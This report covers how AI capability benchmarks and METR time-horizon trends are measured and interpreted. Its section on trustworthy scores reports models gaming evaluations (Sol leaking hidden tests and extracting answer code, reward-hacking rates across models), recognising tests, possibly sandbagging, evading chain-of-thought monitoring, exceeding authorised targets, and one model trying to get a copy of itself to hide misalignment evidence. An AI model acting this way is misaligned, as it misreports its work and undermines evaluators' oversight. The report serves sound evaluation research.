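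Longer tasks need a longer time limit, which increases the total hours of work. If two people each complete 50 tasks of 32 hours, they work 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours. The table shows the same calculation for other task lengths, with costs based on the $150 an hour that METR assumed for contestants in its expenditure horizon trial.

| Length of each task | Human work for 50 tasks, two people each | Pay at $150 an hour |
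| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 hours | 800 hours | $120,000 |
| 16 hours | 1,600 hours | $240,000 |
| 32 hours | 3,200 hours | $480,000 |
| 64 hours | 6,400 hours | $960,000 |
| 128 hours | 12,800 hours | $1,920,000 |

One estimate puts the cost of the 32-hour row at over a million dollars, about twice the figure here. That is plausible because only successful attempts can be used to measure a task's length. If half of the attempts fail and each failure takes as long as a success, pay alone comes to $960,000. Specialists may also charge more than $150 an hour, and the $960,000 doesn't include the cost of writing the tasks.

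Time is also a problem. Ten full-time testers would need eight weeks to complete the 3,200 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model's horizon grows by about 40% in those eight weeks. Hiring more testers would help, but the supply of people who can do a 32-hour machine-learning task and have a free week for it is limited.

A builder could save money by timing one person per task instead of two. If the suite has many tasks, this does less harm than one might expect. ErnestScribbler found that METR's confidence intervals widen by only 14% when they include the uncertainty in the human times. A builder with a fixed budget should therefore usually buy more tasks before more attempts at each one.

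Estimating the times without any human attempts saves much more, but an estimator can be wrong in the same direction on every task, which averaging doesn't fix. ErnestScribbler calculated that a shared error as large as the typical difference between two testers would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

### The ceiling that METR reached in 2026

METR had already enlarged its suite once that year. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, describes an increase from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks taking eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 had measured human times. Only five tasks in the whole suite took 16 hours or more.

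Opus 4.6 came out the following month and passed over 80% of the suite. The confidence interval around its 12-hour horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.4 times the lower end, because the model failed too few long tasks to rule out a much longer horizon (see the first table). At one doubling every 3.6 months, the interval covers more than a year of progress. Lee reports that METR's David Rein stressed that the figure was very noisy. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, and Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether this jump was real or a statistical artefact.

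In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR warns on its results page that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Three months after the expansion, the suite could no longer set a usable upper limit on the best model's horizon.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Marcus considers the alarm about a "broken" chart a distraction. He argues that Mythos had reached the ceiling only at 50% success, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room at 80% and even more at 95%. He is right about 80%. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about three hours, and 197 of the 228 tasks are shorter than eight hours. The suite was still useful for deciding whether to rely on a model at work.

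It was less useful for ruling out danger, because a model that succeeds half the time can try again. If attempts were independent, five tries would produce at least one success 97% of the time. In practice retrying helps less than that, because a model often fails the same task in the same way and the person using it has to recognise which attempt worked. But a cyberattacker can usually tell whether a break-in succeeded, so a 50% horizon matters even if no employer would accept that failure rate.

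Suites of short tasks can saturate too. *Think Fast* measures how long a task models can do without a written chain of thought (CoT). With data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028. The same team tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model nearly saturated the suite and puts its horizon between eight minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. This shows that the forecast was far too low, but the new estimate is imprecise, with the top of its range more than seven times the bottom.

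### METR's update of November 2026

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* warned in March that METR might struggle to build software tasks hard enough to measure agents for the rest of the year. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite whose tasks would take people far longer than those in the original. To make such long tasks practical, they mostly did without human attempts. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the human completion times in the new suite are mostly estimates, a limitation METR acknowledges.

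According to The Information's reporting, as relayed by Faisal, recent models including GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks in the new suite that take a person about a week. The length of task that the best models can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about every four months in recent years on the original chart. The new results therefore show no sign of a slowdown on work that a program can check.

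The one-week figure is much less certain than the minutes and hours METR reported for earlier models. If a work week is 40 hours and the estimated times share an error of the size that ErnestScribbler considered, the true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, before counting any uncertainty in the model's results. The doubling time is more reliable unless the error grows with task length. It could well do so, because people may be good at estimating how long a familiar afternoon's work takes but poor at estimating a month-long project.

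Evaluators can partly check such estimates against the models' results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) did this for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It used item-response theory, which infers a task's difficulty from which systems pass it, much as Epoch AI's index does for whole benchmarks. It then fitted a flexible curve between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are for AI, where METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

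The curve was close to straight in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A tenfold rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

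A similar flat stretch could exist among tasks that take several days. If it did, a small improvement would let a model pass tasks across the whole stretch, which would look like a large jump in its time horizon. Evaluators can find such a stretch only if enough models pass some of those tasks and fail others, and few models can yet pass any. Fithian recommends that evaluators publish diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially when they add longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include such diagnostics in an appendix.

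### Tasks that need judgment

METR also added open-ended tasks relevant to automating AI research that no program can grade. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, although METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

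One likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This has worked very well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check each attempt within seconds. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the result may take months to arrive and experts may still disagree about it. Automatically scored tests therefore concentrate on the kind of work that training improves most. A suite made only of such tests can overstate a model's general ability, even if it includes many long tasks.

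Judgment tasks don't have this bias, but grading them takes a lot of expert time. With 20 tasks, five attempts per model and two graders who each spend half an hour on every attempt, each new model would take 100 hours to grade, whereas a scoring program needs almost no human time. Graders also disagree, and their standards may change as they get used to better work.

The results are also hard to turn into a trend. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is progress, but we can't tell how large the step is or when the next one will come. METR has only a few of these tasks. METR researcher Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that judgment-laden work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on it to remain difficult to establish. In the same article, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models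 fell short on them.

### Using real work and unsolved problems

Testers can give models work that an organisation needs done anyway, instead of inventing tasks. The staff already know what a good result looks like, and the work keeps the vagueness that benchmark writers tend to remove. Epoch AI tried this with six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that all six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, fell short of the standard expected of an employee. Models that have saturated the hardest mathematics benchmarks can evidently still fail ordinary office work.

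OpenAI's internal figures show a similar gap. The company estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A model with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should complete about 84% of six-hour tasks. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's agents worked on different tasks and OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the successes, but the difference is too large to be noise.

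Naam draws a harsher conclusion from company data. As Faisal summarises his figures, the 80% horizon on real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. Extrapolation adds errors to METR's measurements, so part of that gap may come from the forecasting. Naam's comparison still supports testing on real work alongside benchmarks, since the results could keep diverging.

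Using real work to test models has drawbacks. The work changes from month to month, so October's tasks may be harder than March's. Companies also can't publish most of it, so outsiders can't check the difficulty or the grading.

Testers can also avoid the ceiling by using unsolved problems. Epoch AI keeps a collection of mathematics problems that no person has solved. Nobody needs to time human experts on them, and a correct solution is impressive whatever the benchmark's other faults. But each problem can be used only once, because later models may see the published solution in training. Testers can partly avoid this by giving several models the same new problems on the same day.

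Testers learn little about a model's limits when it fails such problems, since every human expert has failed them too. A model could do all the everyday work of a research company and still solve none of them. To find an upper limit on a model's abilities, testers still need tasks that people can do and the model can't.

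## Running a test so that the score can be trusted

Even a suite with hard enough tasks can give a misleading score. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and a poor harness makes it look less capable. Scoring mistakes can do either. A model that recognises the test may also behave differently than it would in ordinary use, which is the hardest of these problems to detect.

### Cheating

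In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that the result depended mostly on how METR counted cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

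A scoring program records a successful cheat as a pass, so the scores alone don't reveal it. Testers have to read what the model did and wrote, usually with another AI model doing the first reading. They then have to decide what to do with the cheating runs. METR published three answers for Sol:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
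| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different results. A model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three, fails two and cheats on five. With a slope of 0.6, counting the cheats as failures gives a 30% success rate and a horizon of 6 hours. Dropping them gives 60% and 26 hours. Counting them as successes gives 80% and 79 hours.

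Each treatment is a guess about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheats as failures assumes it would have failed every time, which gives a lower bound on its capability as long as the testers caught all the cheating. Counting them as successes assumes it would have solved everything. Dropping them assumes it would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful because a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. In Sol's case, dropping the runs also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

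METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure is far above 16 hours, the point at which METR stops trusting its suite. The 11.3-hour figure looks more sensible, but it still counts any cheating that METR missed as a success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Either of the other two figures would put Sol well ahead of Opus 4.6.

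METR fell back on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. That was a reasonable judgment, but a tester who uses the trend to interpret a model's result can't use that result to check whether the trend still holds.

The problem may have grown quickly. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item by Smith, reports that GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's standard rules and 13 hours with the exploits counted. If those figures are right, the treatment of cheating changed the result by a factor of 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and more than 20 for Sol.

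The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it changed or removed tasks that were easy to "reward-hack", meaning a model could get the score without doing the work. Clearer instructions may help too, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. But they won't stop all cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) found that the models it studied cheated even though they knew users didn't want them to.

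Testers should also publish how often each model cheated, because the rates vary widely. The security company Gray Swan ran leading models through 25 scenarios that offered a chance to reward-hack. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The way testers treat cheating hardly affects a score at 0.8%, but it could decide where a model ranks at 62.8%. The rates may be quite different on another suite, so testers need to count the cheating in their own runs.

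### Harness and elicitation

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score reflects both the share of games solved and how many actions the model needs compared with people. GPT-6 Astra got two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, and the gap came mainly from what each harness let the model remember.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two test setups. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning from one step to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces older material with a summary (compaction).

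OpenAI had already found that these two features matter. Its earlier model Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which seemed odd for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol gradually lost the record of its own moves. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to about a sixth. For comparison, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

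OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra showed the same effect:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Another sign of trouble is that Astra scored twice as high in the standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the standard harness keeps. When more effort lowers a score, testers should read the transcripts to find out whether the model or the set-up is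 the cause.

The standard figure is the right one for comparison over time. Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7% in the same harness, a gain of 55 points. The press instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, a gain of 92 points, of which 37 came from changing the harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake.

The 99.9% is a better estimate of the most Astra can do, because it shows how the model performs with software that suits it. Like any score, though, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A company deciding whether a model is dangerous should therefore use the highest score that anyone has obtained, and assume that attackers will do at least as well.

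OpenAI would prefer that everyone compare models using the settings in its products. ARC Prize defends its plain harness as a consistent way to compare different companies' models, and believes that a future system with human-like general intelligence should be able to manage with it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

ARC Prize's approach is sensible, but even a fixed harness favors models that take good notes. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense, so some of the 55-point gain may come from better note-taking rather than better puzzle-solving.

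Safeguards can also lower a score, because a model that refuses a dangerous task gets no credit for it even if it could have done the work. For its evaluation of Sol, METR had access to both the final version and a "railfree" one, and to OpenAI's guide to setting up its own coding harness.

### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified gives models real bugs in open-source programs to fix and runs tests on each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

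Such faults limit how high a score can meaningfully go:

highest meaningful score = 1 − share of questions that reject correct answers

Here 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, so the highest possible score is 83.6%. A model that solves 95% of the 418 remaining problems would score 79.4%. Of its 103 failures, 82 would be caused by flaws in the benchmark. A model that solves 99% of the remaining problems would score 82.8%, only 3.4 points higher, even though it would make a fifth as many real mistakes.

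A score well above the limit is a warning sign. Some flawed tests may accept one correct solution and reject another, so a model can pass a few of them by luck. A model that passes many has probably seen the expected solutions in training. OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems.

Because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, its 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. An audit of failures also can't find tests that are too lenient. METR saw the effect of lenient tests in 2025, when it ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks. It reported that the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Auditors should check a random sample of passes as well as the failures.

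Epoch AI's June 2026 update of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, addressed errors in 42% of its problems. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version. Some errors were probably milder, so the real limit was likely higher.

Faulty questions show up in the results when the best models' scores bunch together below 100%, models from different companies fail the same questions, or several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. After fixing the questions, testers need to run the older models again, or the effect of the fixes will look like progress by the newest model. METR did this in January, when it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using its revised suite and new testing software.

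### Models that recognise the test

All the checks so far assume that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. UK AISI reports that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. A model that recognises a test may still behave as usual, but testers can't assume that it will.

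The worry in a capability test is that the model will deliberately underperform, or sandbag. This might show up as a weak score in one sensitive area from a model that has improved elsewhere. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's results on one group of biological tests fell slightly, and thezvi wonders whether sandbagging played a part. Noise or refusals could just as easily explain a small drop, so the scores can't show whether the model sandbagged.

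When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI model review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. This method works only if the reasoning is informative, and a developer could make it uninformative by training the model to write reasoning that looks harmless. An outside tester can't see whether that has happened, so METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer. The answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results weren't misleading.

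Such assurances need renewing with each model. METR's November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max built on its GPT-5 findings and depended on there being no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could act on. By the Sol evaluation in June 2026, METR was also getting the model's raw chain of thought, updated answers to key parts of the questionnaire from its pilot Frontier Risk Report, and reports of incidents inside OpenAI. METR still relied on OpenAI for much of this.

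Written reasoning also leaves things out. METR tested whether a monitor could tell when a model was using a clue to answer a question that it couldn't otherwise have answered. If the model needed to reason in writing to use the clue, the monitor almost always had enough information to notice. A model may need that kind of reasoning to fake weakness carefully throughout a long task, but it may be able to recognise a test without it. thezvi describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of evaluations, "including silently".

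Another approach is to compare an artificial setting with a realistic one. Suppose a tester gives an agent a chance to delete an incriminating log. The agent deletes it in 0 of 200 runs in an obviously invented company, but in 8 of 200 runs in a copy of a real working environment. The artificial test was misleading. If the agent behaves well in both settings, the tester learns less, because the agent may have recognised both as tests. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed about whether honeypots (scenarios built to tempt a model into misbehaving) give any meaningful evidence.

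A good result can be much weaker evidence if the model knew it was being tested. If a model misbehaves in none of 500 independent test runs, a tester can normally be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below 0.6%. But if it recognised the test in 475 of those runs and behaved well for that reason, only the other 25 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and its true rate there could be as high as 11%. If the model gave no sign that it recognised the test, the tester can't tell which 25 runs to count.

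OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Training may well have fixed the behaviour, but Astra could also have scored zero because it recognised the test.

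METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident that OpenAI shared, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

METR argues that a test before release can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its faults, but that other evidence could. Gathering that evidence requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, including how it trains and monitors its models. Testers can also measure whether a model is capable of such deception. METR has begun exploratory work on how well models can reason about tampering with evaluations. If a model is poor at this even with good elicitation, its other scores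 are more trustworthy.

### A checklist for published scores

1. How did the testers look for cheating, and how did they count it? If cheating was common, look for the score under each treatment.
2. Which harness, tools, reasoning effort and budget did they use? Compare two models only if these match.
3. Does the score need to show progress or a limit? For progress, use the same harness throughout. For a limit, use the highest score from any harness, with safeguards off.
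4. What share of the questions is faulty? Subtract it from 100% and treat differences near that limit with caution.
5. Could the model have seen the questions or answers in training?
6. If the test changed, did the testers run the older models again?
7. Is the score within the range where the test works, and how wide is its confidence interval?
8. Did anyone read the model's reasoning for signs of awareness or sandbagging, and has the developer stated whether it trained the model on how that reasoning looks?
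9. If the score is about behaviour, does evidence from real use agree with it?

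## Telling whether progress has sped up

Even a trustworthy score shows only what one model could do on one date. Researchers need several dated scores to estimate the pace of progress, and they need enough scores to compare two periods before claiming that the pace has changed.

### From dated scores to a doubling time

If the time horizon grows by a constant factor, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Researchers fit that line by least squares, which means they choose the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points:

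log₂ h = a + b × t

Here h is the horizon, t is the model's release date in months, a is the starting level and b is the slope, in doublings per month. The doubling time d is 1/b, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) per year.

Four models that raised the record in 2025 make a small example, with the 50% horizons that METR published in January 2026:

| Model | Release | Horizon | log₂ of horizon in minutes |
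| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 60 minutes | 5.91 |
| o3 | April | 121 minutes | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | August | 214 minutes | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 320 minutes | 8.32 |

The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.254 doublings per month, so the doubling time is 3.9 months. Without Opus 4.5 it would be 3.4 months, and without Claude 3.7 Sonnet it would be 5.0 months. Dropping one model can therefore change the estimate of yearly growth to anywhere from 5-fold to 11-fold.

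For a capability index, researchers fit the line to the scores themselves and get a slope in points per year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports two slopes: 14 points a year since late 2024, from Epoch AI, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025, from OpenAI's internal version of the index. At five points per doubling of the horizon, these correspond to doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. The slopes cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the gap is only weak evidence of a speed-up.

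### Where the line starts

The estimated pace depends heavily on which models the researcher includes. METR calculated it for three periods, using both its original suite and the larger version from January 2026. The last row gives Faisal's figure for METR's November 2026 update.

| Series | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All models since 2019, either suite | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
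| Since 2023, original suite | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, enlarged suite | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, original suite | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024, enlarged suite | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The later start dates give faster growth partly because they follow a plateau. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, had only about 5. Lee puts o1, released in December 2024, at 40 minutes. It was OpenAI's first reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. A trend line that starts in 2024 begins at the end of the plateau and includes the whole jump. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon doubled every six months, close to the long-run pace.

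The plateau doesn't explain everything, though, because the pace stayed fast after the jump. The horizon rose from 40 minutes for o1 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is three doublings in 11 months.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. Moving to the enlarged suite lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The trend became steeper because the early estimates fell and a later one rose, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

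Estimates also change as new models come out. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Five months later, METR's original suite gave 109 days for the period since 2024, nearly twice the historical pace.

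These differences have a large effect on forecasts. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, one more year of growth gives a horizon of 19 hours at the pace since 2019, 37 hours at the pace since 2023 and 93 hours at the pace since 2024. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes choosing between the long-run and recent trends in January 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median forecast to 24 because the recent pace might be faster. By March she thought even 24 hours was much too low. The one-week result in METR's November update is closest to the 37-hour forecast, but its uncertainty is wide enough to fit nearly all of the forecasts.

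The November pace of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is slower than the 89 days in METR's January table, but the two numbers can't show that progress slowed in 2026. The November pace falls just inside the 95% interval for the pace since 2023, which runs from 107 to 161 days. METR gave no interval for the 89 days, and the November figure comes from a different suite.

### One slope or two

Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, because the extra slope can absorb noise. A better test is to compare how well each fit predicts scores that weren't used to make it. Suppose an index stands at 100, 107, 114, 128 and 142 in successive years. The best single line rises 10.5 points a year and predicts about 150 for the next year. Two lines, with slopes of 7 and then 14, predict 156. If the next score is 155, the two lines predicted it more accurately. A researcher can repeat this test at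 many past dates, each time fitting only the scores available by then.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran this test on four measures with eight candidate curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early models, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another model and repeated the process. It also tried a version that interpolates between releases day by day, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

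| Measure | Sign of acceleration since 2023? |
| --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Yes |
| Index built from several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| Index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding benchmark | No |

Across the first three measures, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several continuously accelerating curves, including a hyperbola, fit nearly as well, but they imply that progress will keep getting faster rather than continue at a new constant pace. The test also can't identify what caused the faster progress, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer in the same few months.

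A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 scores best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its test could have missed a real break in the trend.

All three positive cases are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these subjects, where answers are easy to check and so suit reinforcement learning. Few benchmarks in other subjects cover a wide enough range of models for this test. Epoch AI's result is good evidence that progress sped up in programming and mathematics, but it doesn't show whether progress also sped up in legal work or in choosing research directions. The speed-up may not extend to all programming either, since WeirdML, which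 was not one of the positive cases, also requires models to write code.

Naam objects that progress on real work is much slower. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew far less from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. OpenAI's success rates suggest a faster pace over a longer period. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, roughly as these figures imply, the horizon doubled about every 4.0 months based on the shorter tasks and every 3.3 months based on the longer ones.

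Naam is right that the level is far below what benchmarks suggest, but these figures can't show whether the pace of progress is too, because OpenAI's staff may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved.

A one-off jump can also look like a change of slope until there is data from more models. Claude Mythos was far above the trend on METR's chart, but Marcus notes that it was not far off trend on Epoch AI's index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but argues that including the unreleased models rules this out.

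The measured speed-up also depends on the comparison period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9 times, but METR cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. If it was, a return to normal growth would look like acceleration.

### METR's correction of March 2026

In January 2026, one of the main researchers behind the time horizon warned in METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of its measurements. For example, METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 870 minutes. On 3 March, less than a month after the model's release, METR corrected a calculation mistake, which lowered the estimate by 17% to 719 minutes. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

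The mistake was in how METR fitted each model's success curve. The calculation used regularisation, here a penalty on steep slopes, to stop the fit from following noise (METR, 2026). The penalty made every curve too flat. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its curve drops to 50% only among the longest tasks, and flattening the curve lengthened the model's horizon. For weak models, the penalty tended to shorten the horizon instead. Both effects made progress look faster than it was.

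The correction had little effect on the long trend, changing the doubling time between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026 from 2.8 months to 2.9. But some people had drawn conclusions from the latest point alone. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, compared the 870 minutes with GPT-5.2's 394 and got a doubling time of 49 days. Akimov suggested a specific breakthrough at Anthropic and made a "MAJOR update" to the newsletter's forecasting model, but also classed the jump as within normal variation.

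The correction alone would not have prevented that error. Opus 4.6's interval runs from about 5 hours to 66 hours, and GPT-5.2's estimate of about 6 hours falls inside it. The two models' results are therefore compatible with anything from no growth to a doubling every 16 days.

Other reasonable choices would have lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by more than the correction did:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
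| --- | --- |
| METR's corrected method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| One common slope for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in the human task times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the task times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The common slope predicted held-out results better than any other method METR compared. The adjustment for task times is much less certain, since METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

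Most of these changes affect older models much less, so they flatten the end of the trend. Even at 5 hours 20 minutes, the doubling time since GPT-4o would be 3.5 months, about half the long-run figure. The speed-up since 2024 remains after these changes, but the apparent extra jump in February 2026 may disappear.

METR was right to publish the correction and the alternatives. The Indian Express reported that by April, Wall Street investors were studying the chart for signs that AI progress was slowing or accelerating. The newest point on the chart is likely to change, possibly after people have already acted on it.

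### The UK institute's cyber series

Cyberattack skills show a similar pattern. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% success when finding and exploiting weaknesses in a computer system. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold per year. In February 2026, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing 5.9-fold per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

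The February estimate didn't depend on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The suite was nearly too easy for the two newer models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 passed five of them every time. Both are clearly ahead of earlier models, but the suite can't measure by how much.

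AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But in AISI's larger simulated attacks, recent models gained the most from bigger token budgets, so the limit probably leads AISI to underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

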